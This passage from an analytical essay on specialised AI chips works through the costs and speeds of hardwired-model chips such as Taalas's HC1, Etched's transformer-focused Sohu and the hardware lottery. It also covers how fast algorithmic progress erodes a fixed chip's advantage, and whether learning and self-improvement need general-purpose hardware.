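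Any larger change needs a new chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. Taalas expects to turn a model it has never seen before into working hardware in about two months, compared with Dean's estimate of 18 to 24 months for an ordinary chip.

### The HC1 against a busy GPU

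The HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200 when each serves a single user. But operators rarely run a GPU for one user at a time, and batching requests from several users raises the H200's total output far above its single-user speed of 230 tokens per second.

A rough calculation shows how far. The H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, and the model's weights take up 16 billion bytes at their original precision. Each token of a conversation adds about 131,000 bytes to the key-value cache. Taalas tested its chip on prompts of 1,000 tokens with answers of 1,000 tokens, so the average length while the model writes is about 1,500 tokens, or 0.2 billion bytes. For 100 users at once, the GPU reads

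16 billion + 100 × 0.2 billion = 36 billion bytes

per step. This takes 7.5 milliseconds and produces 100 tokens, which makes about 13,000 tokens per second. Nvidia's figure for one user is about three-quarters of the theoretical limit of 300. If the GPU falls short by the same proportion here, it produces about 10,000 tokens per second in total.

The HC1's total output is then less than twice the GPU's, although each of its users gets an answer more than 100 times as fast. Its energy advantage shrinks too. At 250 watts and 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 uses about 15 millijoules per token. A 700-watt GPU uses 70 millijoules per token when it produces 10,000 tokens per second, and would use about 3,000 when serving a single user if it drew full power.

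This calculation may underestimate the HC1's total output, because the 17,000 tokens per second are for one user and Bajic gives no total for several. Every layer of the model has its own circuit, so in principle the first layer could start on a second user's token while later layers finish the first user's. The total would then be higher than 17,000 tokens per second.

The Kaitchup gives a figure of $0.0075 per million tokens for the HC1, compared with $0.10 for the same model on Cerebras's service, but doesn't explain whether the lower figure is a price or only a production cost. The HC1 figure works out to 46 cents for each hour that a card runs at full speed. Electricity would be only about 2 cents of that, at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A GPU that costs $3 an hour, the price assumed earlier, and produces 10,000 tokens per second would cost about 8 cents per million tokens. On these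 numbers, the HC1's tokens cost about a tenth as much, but this saving depends on Taalas's own figure and on customers accepting the lower quality.

### AMD's purchase and the wait for a larger model

In August AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas. AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its own accelerators and sell systems that combine hardwired chips with its Instinct GPUs. Nvidia had already paired Groq's chips with its own GPUs in much the same way.

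박 reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026) that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same price. Up to $1.4 billion of it depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet.

Llama 3.1 8B is far too small to do the work of a skilled person, so the value of the approach depends on larger models. In February Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model in the spring and a frontier model on the HC2 in the winter. Neither SiliconANGLE's August report nor 박's November report mentions a larger hardwired model in service. According to SiliconANGLE, the HC2 is aimed at models of about 20 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

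A bigger model has to be spread over many chips. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, has 671 billion weights and would fill 84 chips with the HC1's capacity. In a simulation reported by The Kaitchup, this model reached 12,000 tokens per second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so each would need some manufacturing tools of its own.

### A 120-billion-weight model in metal wires

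Those tools are photomasks, the stencils through which a factory prints each layer of a chip with light. A set for one 5 nm chip design has about 70 masks and costs around $30 million. For an ordinary chip this is a one-time expense, since every copy uses the same set.

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calculated what it would take to hardwire GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. With a separate constant multiplier for each weight, the circuits would cover 176,000 square millimetres. The largest chip a factory can print is a little over 800 square millimetres, so the model would need more than 200 chips. Each chip would be different and need its own set of masks. At $30 million per set, the masks would cost over $6 billion.

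Storing the weights in the wiring reduces this cost in two ways. It shrinks the circuits by a factor of 15, so the model fits on 16 chips, and 16 full sets of masks would cost $480 million. The chips can also share most of their masks, because they differ only in the wires that carry the weights. Liu and colleagues put these wires in the upper layers of the chip, where they can be relatively coarse. All 16 chips therefore use the same masks for the finest layers, which require extreme ultraviolet light. These masks cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones.

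Sharing works only if the identical part of the chip can accommodate any set of weights. In one neuron, 1,000 inputs might have a weight of 3, while in another only 50 do. Each neuron therefore has 106 small counters with room for 32 inputs each, and the upper wires assign counters to weight values as needed. Ninety full counters would hold 2,880 inputs, and the other 16 allow for one partly filled counter per weight value.

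In total, 60 of the 70 masks are the same for every chip. The estimated costs imply that the shared masks cost about $28 million and each chip's own ten masks about $2.3 million:

28 + 16 × 2.3 ≈ $65 million

That is 7.4 times less than $480 million. Combined with the 15-fold reduction in area, it gives the 112-fold saving that Liu and colleagues report. When the model's weights change but its structure stays the same, only the chips' own masks need replacing, which costs about $37 million.

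Nobody has built these chips. Liu and colleagues completed the layout, checked it against the factory's design rules and simulated the speed of the whole system. They predict 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule. They measured 45 tokens per second on an H100 GPU running the same model. The predicted system is 5,555 times as fast as the GPU and 1,047 times as energy-efficient.

The hardwired system reaches its speed by working on up to 216 conversations at once, which weakens the comparison. Each conversation then gets about 1,160 tokens per second, 26 times the GPU's 45. Liu and colleagues don't state how many conversations the GPU was handling, and 45 tokens per second is surprisingly low even for one. GPT-oss uses only 4 of its 128 sub-networks for each token, so the GPU has to read only about 5 billion weights, or 2.5 billion bytes, per token. The H100 in the test reads 3.35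 trillion bytes per second, which would allow up to about 1,300 tokens per second for a single user.

### Why a thousandfold energy saving becomes eightfold in money

Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated three-year costs of a rack of eight hardwired systems and a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

| | Hardwired rack | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.44 | 1 |
| Chips, including design and masks | $184 million | $300 million |
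| Servers, networking and building | $2 million | $185 million |
| Electricity | $0.2 million | $45 million |
| New weights after one year and after two | $89 million | none |
| Total | $275 million | $530 million |

The rack costs about half as much as the cluster and produces 4.44 times as many tokens, so each dollar buys 8.57 times as much output. Without the yearly updates, each dollar would buy 12.65 times as much.

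The saving in electricity is as large as promised. But electricity is less than a tenth of the cluster's cost, so even a chip that used none could save only $45 million on electricity. Most of the cluster's cost is for GPUs and their servers. The hardwired rack needs far fewer chips and servers, but its owner has to pay for design, masks and updates, which make up almost all of the $275 million.

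The factor of 8.57 therefore depends heavily on demand. Ten racks could use the same design and masks and produce ten times as many tokens as one. Ignoring the cost of making the extra chips, they would cost about $295 million, and the advantage over GPUs would be about 80-fold. If demand were less than one rack can serve, the advantage would shrink and could disappear.

The comparison also depends on the GPU's speed of 45 tokens per second. If better software or larger batches let each H100 produce 390 tokens per second, the two options would cost the same per token. That is less than a third of the speed that memory allows for a single user, so a well-run GPU cluster might well be cheaper than one hardwired rack. At 390 tokens per second, the hardwired rack's energy advantage would fall from 1,047-fold to about 120-fold, assuming the GPUs drew the same power as before.

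### Dividing the design cost by the number of chips

Taalas's costs are easier to check because it has built its chip. Bajic reports that a team of 24 people spent $30 million on the first product. Liu and colleagues estimate a similar cost, $38 million, for a model of the same size.

Suppose each card runs at 17,000 tokens per second for a year without a break, after which a better model replaces it. It produces about 536 billion tokens in that time. Its share of the $30 million depends on how many cards Taalas makes:

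| Cards made | Design cost per card | Design cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300,000 | 56 cents |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 5.6 cents |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | 0.56 cents |
| 100,000 | $300 | 0.06 cents |

If The Kaitchup's figure of 0.75 cents per million tokens excludes the cost of designing the chip, spreading that cost over 1,000 cards would bring the total to about 6.3 cents, only slightly below the 8 cents estimated for a GPU. The costs would be equal at about 750 cards. Those cards would produce a trillion tokens a day, and the owners would need customers for all of them. Because the chip is so fast, fewer cards are needed to meet the demand for any one model, which leaves fewer cards to share the design cost.

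Later models on the same platform should be much cheaper, because Taalas has already paid for the tools and the shared layers. Liu and colleagues put the cost of ten upper-layer masks at $2.3 million, so two new ones might cost around half a million dollars, plus engineering. At that price, even a few dozen cards could be worth making.

Costs also rise more slowly than model size. Liu and colleagues estimate one-time costs of $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. It has 125 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B but would cost only 12 times as much to hardwire, because its chips would share most of their masks.

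Older technology lowers the starting cost further. Li estimates that a set of masks for 28 nm chips costs $2 million to $3 million, which adds about $250 to each chip in a run of 10,000 and $2.50 in a run of a million. Li imagines these chips as cartridges for home computers, where such large runs are plausible.

### How much circuitry a fixed weight saves

Li's design, the Immutable Tensor Architecture, uses the second of the three methods, a separate multiplier for each weight. In an idealised simulation, a hardwired multiply-accumulate took 243 logic gates and a general one took 1,180, or 4.85 times as many. Li expects this advantage to fall to 1.62 times once the wiring is included.

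Li also tested the idea on reprogrammable logic, where 64 hardwired multipliers took up 788 of the chip's logic blocks and 64 general ones took up 1,425, a saving of 1.81 times. But when Li tested a complete small network with 16,384 weights, the hardwired version needed 15 times as many blocks as the ordinary one and was too big for the chip. The ordinary network occupied 11,309 blocks, enough for only about 500 general multipliers, so it must have used each multiplier for many weights in turn. A hardwired multiplier can serve only one weight, so the hardwired network needed far more multipliers and was larger overall, even though each multiplier was smaller.

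The same problem affects Li's cost estimates, such as $165 for a chip package holding a model with 7 billion weights. The estimates include the area needed to store the weights as bits but leave out the multipliers. At 243 gates each, the multipliers for a model with only 1.1 billion weights would need about a trillion transistors, 20 times as many as the HC1 has. Taalas avoided needing so many by storing its weights far more compactly.

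Li's model predicts energy savings of 50 times for the chip alone and 10 to 15 times for the whole system, compared with a GPU that fetches every weight from outside memory for each use, as it would for a single user. The computer's ordinary processor handles the attention step. The hardwired chip would finish its part of each token in 64 microseconds, but Li expects a laptop's processor to take 50 to 100 milliseconds for attention, which limits the system to 10 to 20 tokens per second.

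Fixed weights save more where rewritable memory is bulky. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes an image generator designed for circuits that work only at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. These circuits switch within trillionths of a second and use very little energy, but their rewritable memory takes up a lot of space. For two of the paper's networks, rewritable weights would take 6.8 and 11 times as much logic as hardwired ones, not counting the memory to store them.

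These ratios come from design software and a cost model. The networks are also tiny. The two in this comparison generate 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, and when Kamal and Pedram tried 16 × 16 pixel photographs, none of their models produced recognisable objects. Their result shows how large the penalty for programmability can be in one unusual technology, but it can't be applied to ordinary silicon, where Li measured a factor of less than two.

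### Models made of glass

Wright and colleagues point out that hardwiring the weights does not help with the attention step or its key-value cache, either in the HC1 or in the design by Liu and colleagues. The predicted power use of the Liu design supports this point, with the hardwired weights using 77 of each chip's 308 watts and the on-chip memory for attention using 86.

Wright and colleagues propose a more radical kind of fixed hardware, which they call a physical foundation model. It would be an analogue device whose natural behaviour carries out the whole computation, including the steps between the layers and perhaps attention. Their main example is a block of glass in which tiny variations bend light. A light pattern representing the input enters on one side, the variations act as the weights and mix the light as it passes through, and detectors on the other side read the result.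 At high intensity the glass also responds non-linearly, which is necessary for a network of several layers.

They estimate that each weight needs a volume of roughly one wavelength cubed. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit into a cube with sides of 1 centimetre, a thousand trillion into one with sides of 10 centimetres, and a million trillion into one with sides of 1 metre. Existing chips with adjustable resistors hold fewer than 100 million weights. An ordinary computer could hardly use a model with a million trillion weights, because reading them once would take about 90 days at one byte per weight and a trillion bits per second.

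Wright and colleagues think models of this size may be necessary for human-like intelligence, given the brain's 100 trillion synapses and the complexity of its neurons. But that argument is speculative, and today's models already do much skilled work with far fewer weights. The projections for the glass block are rough calculations about a device nobody has made. A real block would differ slightly from its design, so it might need programmable circuits to correct its output. Wright and colleagues also accept that nobody would use such hardware without a practical way to train models that large.

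## What happens when the algorithm changes before the chip pays for itself

In 1998, Anders Sandberg asked about special-purpose hardware and about how much algorithms matter. The questions are connected because a chip built for one algorithm loses its value if a better algorithm needs different circuits. Premise 3 therefore requires designers to know years ahead which operations AI will use.

Moravec answered neither question directly, but in his reply to Sandberg he guessed that methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets" were much better for robots. Nerve cells are slow and have to work in large numbers at once, whereas a robot can have a fast processor that takes one step after another. An engineer who had built chips for these specialized methods would have chosen the wrong operations.

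### The Connection Machine and Deep Blue

Moravec distrusted special-purpose machines partly because those for robot vision had always taken about five years to become usable. Another reason was the Connection Machine, which the economist Hanson had mentioned when asking how much computing power AI researchers had before 1990.

The CM-2 linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at its manufacturer and tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. The machine was very good at problems that matched its grid, but this program had to line up two separate grids again and again, and messages between the processors took too long. Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second). His desktop workstation delivered 20, so two workstations would have done the same job more cheaply.

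Deep Blue avoided this trouble because the rules of chess don't change. Its general-purpose part ran at about 1,000 MIPS, but at chess the whole machine performed like a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. If speeds doubled every year, ordinary computers starting at 1,000 MIPS would have taken more than 11 years to reach that level. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected general-purpose computers to pass Deep Blue's specialised strength in the coming decades and then match people at more common skills.

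Clemmensen wanted Deep Blue's speed without its inflexibility. Reprogrammable logic chips cost about $20 each, and Clemmensen guessed that one could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. Replacing all 256 would then cost about $5,120, and the owner could reprogram the new chips for other jobs. Because they were ordinary commercial parts, they would also improve about as fast as ordinary computers. Clemmensen concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed and that the rest was "merely" a matter of programming.

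By Moravec's own measure this was premature. He put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, 33 times Deep Blue's 3 million, and matching it would take about $170,000 worth of these chips. The 3 million figure also applies only to tasks that repeat one small calculation endlessly, and rewiring a chip doesn't give a task that structure. Clemmensen expected programmers to learn the design languages quickly, but 22 years later Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, still described coding even simple algorithms for such chips as painful and slow.

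### How fast a lead disappears

Moravec's five-year delay can be put into a formula. Suppose a special chip would be G times as good as the general-purpose alternative if it were ready today. It takes a time T to come into use, and the alternative doubles in performance per dollar every d. Then

remaining advantage = G / 2^(T/d)

If ordinary computers become twice as good every year, they improve 2⁵ = 32 times during a five-year delay. A special chip designed with a tenfold lead would then be 10/32, or about a third, as good as an ordinary computer when it enters use.

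General-purpose hardware now improves much more slowly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that the arithmetic a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, doubling every 2.3 years. After five years at this rate, a special-purpose chip that started with a tenfold lead would still have a 2.2-fold lead.

The delay can also be shorter, such as the two months Taalas expects to need for a new hardwired chip. Such a chip competes mainly with newer models that do the same work with less computing. If the computing needed halves every eight months, a two-month delay divides the chip's advantage by 2^(2/8), or about 1.2.

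The formula gives the advantage on the day the chip starts work, but the owner needs that advantage to last until the chip has earned back its cost. A chip that takes two years to design and is used for three must still have an advantage after five years of progress. The formula also assumes that the special chip is never improved. But a company that keeps releasing new versions benefits from better transistors, as its rivals do, and can hold its lead as long as it keeps up with them.

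In the formula, G has to be the gain on real programs, which was a factor of two over a desktop for Moravec's program on the CM-2. The formula also leaves out the one-time design cost. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

A more serious omission is that algorithms can change suddenly. According to TechPowerUp, chips that could only mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum became worthless when Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining. No value of G would have prevented this. If such a change has a 10% chance of happening each year, a chip has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years without one. At 30% a year, that chance falls to 17%.

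### How hardware selects algorithms

Hooker's essay is about how hardware affects which research ideas succeed. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were bad at matrix multiplication, so training networks with many layers was impractical. Engineers built special machines for AI in those years, but most of them, including the Connection Machine, suited the logic-based programs that AI researchers then preferred, and they ran neural networks poorly. GPUs were designed for graphics but happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year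 later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This history counts against premise 3, since the AI chips of the 1980s were built for the wrong kind of AI. But the lottery can also make premise 3 come true. Once a type of hardware is everywhere, researchers favour algorithms that run well on it, so the operations stay the same. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an attempt to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance collapsed on GPUs and TPUs, which engineers had tuned for matrix multiplication. An idea that runs badly on the available hardware is expensive to test at a large scale, so few people will find out whether it works.

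*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the transformer. GPUs handle its large, regular matrix operations well, which attracted more money, better tools and larger experiments. The transformer's dominance came to look inevitable, though it was partly a matter of convenience. The paper doesn't claim that any alternative is better. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, so the size of the effect is unknown.

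The cost of human-level AI depends more on whether transformers are good enough to reach it than on whether they are the best design. If they are good enough, the lottery helps chip designers by keeping the algorithm they design for stable, but if they aren't, specialised chips will make it harder to find the design that is needed. In 2020 Hooker doubted that ever larger networks would reach human intelligence, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. Since then, the training compute used by the largest models has grown about fivefold each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this growth to better performance across various tasks. This is some evidence against Hooker's doubt, though it doesn't rule out a better design.

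### Etched's bet on the transformer

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. It would not run convolutional or recurrent networks, or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. The company wrote that if another architecture replaced the transformer, "our chips will be useless".

Etched argued that GPUs use little of their silicon for multiplication. Nvidia's H100 has about 270,000 multiply-add circuits in its tensor cores. At 10,000 transistors each, they use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability and expected eight Sohu chips to replace 160 H100s. This overstates the possible saving, because the other 97% includes memory and connections that a transformer also needs. The comparison was also a projection, since Etched did not get its first chips back from the factory until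 2026.

Etched argued that running a leading model could cost $10 billion, so a 1% improvement would be worth $100 million, as much as the most expensive custom chip project. It also counted on the hardware lottery to protect its investment, because a new architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Etched's Sohu chip. If Sohu were ten times as fast as a GPU, the new architecture would need to be more than ten times as efficient as a transformer.

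According to *Why You Should Join Etched*, Sohu would be able to run transformers of different sizes, with different attention mechanisms and activation functions. XPU.pub (2024) doubted that this flexibility would be enough, and described a network processor with a fixed circuit that extracted five values from each packet of data. By the time the chip was finished, the customer wanted seven, so the circuit was useless. The move from convolutional networks to transformers had already made data-centre chips designed only for convolutional networks obsolete.

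By 2026 the company had widened its plan. Etched (2026) announced in June that its first chip worked and was running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba. The first three are families of transformers, but Mamba is a state-space model, one of the types that Etched had warned would make its chips useless. Raghuram and Wang (2026), in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, write that the system is "not a transformer-only machine". Hamid (2026), in *Etched*, writes that the company's thesis "expanded to inference more broadly" as the market changed. All three work for firms that invested in Etched and gain if customers see the chip as flexible, but a chip that runs Mamba clearly isn't limited to transformers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists Etched among the start-ups designing chips specifically for transformers.

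The advantages that Etched now advertises don't depend on a fixed algorithm. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes multipliers that run at less than half the usual voltage, and a fast memory pool that many chips share. As Hamid notes, a circuit's switching power grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that power to about a quarter. The saving applies to any network made of multiplications.

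Etched is doing well commercially. The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in signed contracts. In *From Zero to One* (2026), Etched announced in August that the first rack had gone to Jane Street, a trading firm, and that investors had valued the company at $21 billion. Jane Street tested the chip and then led the investment, so its praise is informed but not neutral. This success doesn't show whether the original bet was right, because the product customers are buying can run other architectures.

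### Changes since 2024

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* describes the changes a chip designer faces: "Models change every few weeks", conversations get longer, and researchers keep reinventing attention. A chip that ran only the transformers of 2024 would have remained usable after most of these changes.

| Change in models or training | Effect on a transformer-only inference chip |
|---|---|
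| New training methods | None, because the chip only runs finished models |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | Same operations, but more tokens to produce |
| Much longer conversations | Works if the memory can hold the key-value cache |
| Wider use of mixtures of experts | Works if the chip can route tokens and has fast links to other chips |
| New forms of attention | Depends on how much of the attention step is programmable |
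| Weights of 4 bits | Works, but with little gain if the multipliers can't be split |
| State-space layers, as in Mamba | Fails |

One of the new training methods is Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights. According to METR (2026), it came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs, and developers then used it to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. An inference chip never uses Muon, so it can run the resulting models as easily as any others.

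A chip with a fixed circuit for attention is poorly suited to Mamba, which replaces attention. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after each token, instead of storing a key-value cache that grows with the conversation. The chip has no circuit for this update. It might send the step to an ordinary processor, but that would be slow if the step occurs in many layers.

A hardwired-model chip can't benefit from any of these changes until its maker produces a new version.

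### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for models that match an earlier model's ability with less training compute than any model before them.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a threefold improvement per year, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* suggests about 4.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest figure,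 for models catching up with abilities that others have already reached. One participant in the discussion of that piece considered 16 to 26 times a year reasonable, if slightly high, and 60 an overestimate.

These rates matter most for hardwired-model chips. Suppose such a chip starts with a tenfold cost advantage, takes two months to make and is used for a year. The table shows how much of that advantage is left at the end of the year of use, assuming the cost of running a model of a given ability falls as fast as the amount of computing needed to train it.

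| Improvement per year | Time for the computing needed to halve | Advantage left after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.8 times |
| 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 0.7 times |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 0.08 times |

With threefold improvement a year, the chip is still well ahead when it retires. With tenfold improvement, a newer model on a GPU overtakes it after a year, about two months before it retires. Running costs may fall more slowly than training costs, which would keep the chip ahead for longer. But if AI takes over much of AI research, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats as a possibility, progress would speed up and every figure in the last column would fall.

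Chips that can load new models benefit from this progress unless it requires operations they don't support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where the progress came from by undoing one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and together, all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

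The large gains came from two other changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to transformers, worth an estimated factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, worth a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the explained progress. The largest networks tested had only 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 relies on extending a trend far beyond that size.

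If they are right, a transformer chip from 2017 could have run models with most of the later improvements, given enough memory, because the better balance changes how many weights a model has and the smaller improvements mostly alter details or the training. A chip built only for LSTMs would have fallen behind by a factor of hundreds, however good its circuits were. One such switch between 2012 and 2023 is roughly the 10% a year assumed earlier, though a single event is very weak evidence for a rate.

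### Slower general-purpose chips and a much larger market

In Moravec's day, it made more sense to wait for faster microprocessors than to build special-purpose chips. Hooker notes that microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Funding was also scarce. Moravec recalled that everything spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer.

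Both conditions have changed. General-purpose hardware is improving more slowly, and Etched argued in 2024 that the arithmetic speed of GPUs per unit of chip area had hardly risen in four years. Demand has also grown. Raghuram and Wang report that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about 300 times as many as two years earlier. They argue that a task justifies specialized hardware once it is large enough and its form is stable enough.

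By a rough calculation, a company as large as Google could recover a chip's design cost quickly. If a million tokens cost Google 10 cents to produce, which is an assumed figure, its bill would be $320 million a month. A chip that cut this by 10% would save $32 million a month and repay a design cost of $100 million in just over three months. The algorithm would have little time to change between the first delivery and that point.

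But a large market doesn't shorten the two or three years it takes to design a chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the major vendors now release new accelerators about once a year. To match that pace, a company that needs three years per chip has to work on three generations at once, and Verdict reports that Etched is doing this.

Graphics chips also complicate the argument about stability. Raghuram and Wang cite graphics as a task that justified its own hardware, but manufacturers later made much of that hardware programmable because, according to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), they could no longer foresee every use. Etched also moved toward programmable hardware before it delivered its first rack.

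*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* proposes using AI to design new hardware quickly for each new need, rather than making the chip itself flexible. It predicts that these chips will deliver more than twice the performance per dollar of human designs. Faster design would help even if the chips were no better. If the yearly chance of a ruinous algorithm change is 10%, cutting the design time from three years to one would lower the chance of such a change before the first sale from 27% to 10%.

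## Whether learning and self-improvement need general-purpose hardware

If AI could design new chips quickly, building a chip for one algorithm would be less risky. Designing chips is also one way AI could improve itself, and critics of specialised hardware have argued that self-improvement needs machines that can run any program. This depends on whether an AI system is changing its weights, its methods or its hardware, because each kind of change requires something different from the chip.

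### Changing the weights, the method or the chip

| What changes | Example | What the hardware must be able to alter |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, under a fixed rule | Training a language model on new text | The numbers in its memory |
| The training rule or the network design | Replacing recurrent networks with transformers | The order of operations, and sometimes the operations themselves |
| The hardware | Designing a new AI chip | Nothing in existing chips, but a factory has to make new ones |

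Ordinary training needs rewritable memory but no new programs. A new training rule changes the order of operations. For example, an accelerator that can already train networks can run the Muon optimizer after a software update, because Muon consists largely of extra matrix multiplications, but a circuit wired for an older rule could not run it. If a new method needs an operation that the accelerator lacks, the owner needs a GPU, a CPU or reprogrammable logic.

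An AI that designs chips can run on any hardware, but it also has to use design and simulation software, which is full of branches and runs mostly on CPUs.

Much of what people call self-improvement needs no new circuits. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists ways AI could improve without better hardware. Better training data, prompts and fine-tuning change only numbers or text. Scaffolding, the code that connects a model to tools or other models, runs on a CPU. Only new network designs and training algorithms change what the AI chip has to do.

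Those changes can be valuable, however. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run image-recognition networks of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. A chip with a 2012 network built in would not have benefited, while an accelerator could have run the newer networks if it supported their operations.

### The dispute over a factor of 10,000

Jacob Cannell's estimate that CPUs are inefficient by a factor of about 10,000 comes from an online discussion in the early 2010s. Cannell was arguing that AI would keep getting cheaper even if transistors stopped shrinking, because better-suited hardware alone would provide "a decade of exponential gain". The decade is a loose figure, since a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, which fit into ten years only if performance doubles every nine months. At one doubling every two years, the gain would equal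 almost 27 years of progress.

One reader asked how anyone could know the figure when so little was known about the algorithms of human-level AI. Cannell replied that the algorithm hardly mattered, because every serious approach consisted essentially of large matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps. An ASIC would run these much faster "once you are willing to settle on the algorithms involved". Analogue circuits would bring a further gain, since an exact digital multiplier takes tens or hundreds of thousands of transistors and the algorithm needs only a rough weighted sum.

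Cannell was right about the operations, since the transformer, which came later, also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. But Cannell gave no calculation for the factor of 10,000, and measured gains from specialisation alone have been far smaller for neural networks. Google's first TPU, for example, was 29 times as fast as a CPU of its day. Digital designers have also obtained part of the saving from analogue circuits by using numbers with fewer bits. According to Etched, a multiply-add circuit in an H100 takes about 10,000 transistors.

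A critic objected that settling on an algorithm "prevents you from directly improving your algorithms". A system that learns as flexibly as a person might have to change its own methods a lot.

Cannell answered that a fixed circuit can contain the learning rule. On this view, one basic circuit repeats throughout the brain's cortex, and learning mostly adjusts the strengths of its synapses. A chip that copied both the circuit and the rule would learn as the brain does, without needing a new algorithm. Cannell pointed out that when people receive camera images through electrodes on the tongue, the tongue's part of the cortex gradually develops crude vision. The critic thought that evolution might still have tuned the visual areas for vision, and that nobody understood the cortex well enough to be sure.

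For learning that only changes weights, Cannell's answer is correct. The cortex is a weak example, since nobody knows its learning rule. Geoffrey Hinton writes in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* that there is no convincing evidence that the cortex passes errors backwards as backpropagation does. Backpropagation is a better example, because it is also a fixed rule and has produced language models with a wide range of skills.

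The critic also argued that the more flexible an algorithm is, the less it gains from hardwiring. Cannell called this "not at all true", but the two were using "flexible" differently. A neural network is flexible because different weights make it do different things, but its steps come in the same order whatever the weights are, so hardwiring suits it very well. Programs that are flexible because each step depends on the result of the last gain much less. Some cryptocurrencies, for instance, use calculations with heavy memory access and unpredictable branching to discourage custom chips. Such chips have typically achieved only about a threefold gain, despite a large financial incentive to do better.

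Cannell went further and said that a better algorithm would be no reason to run AI in software. That holds only while the chip's advantage exceeds the gain from the new algorithm. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 10,000-fold advantage lasts more than eight years, but a tenfold one lasts about two.

The critic replied that many generations of rapid improvement would be easier without making new hardware each time. Cannell agreed that this tradeoff existed, but expected it to shift towards specialised chips because transistors would improve more slowly and algorithms would eventually have less room for improvement than hardware. Transistor improvement has since slowed, but algorithms still have room to improve, since even the lower estimates of their progress exceed the 35% annual improvement in arithmetic per dollar.

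In the end Cannell expected a mixture of processors. Most of the hardware would be specialised for the repeated calculations, but programmers could still arrange those calculations into many different networks. Ordinary CPUs would handle jobs such as factoring large numbers. This fairly describes today's AI servers. Cannell also conceded most of the critic's point, because such hardware can run new network designs.

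### What training requires of a chip

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. Running a network takes one multiply-accumulate for each weight, or two operations. Training then has to send the errors backwards, which takes another multiply-accumulate per weight. It also has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, by multiplying the error at the weight's output by the number at its input and adding up these products over the batch. That is a third multiply-accumulate, so the total is

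2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per weight per token

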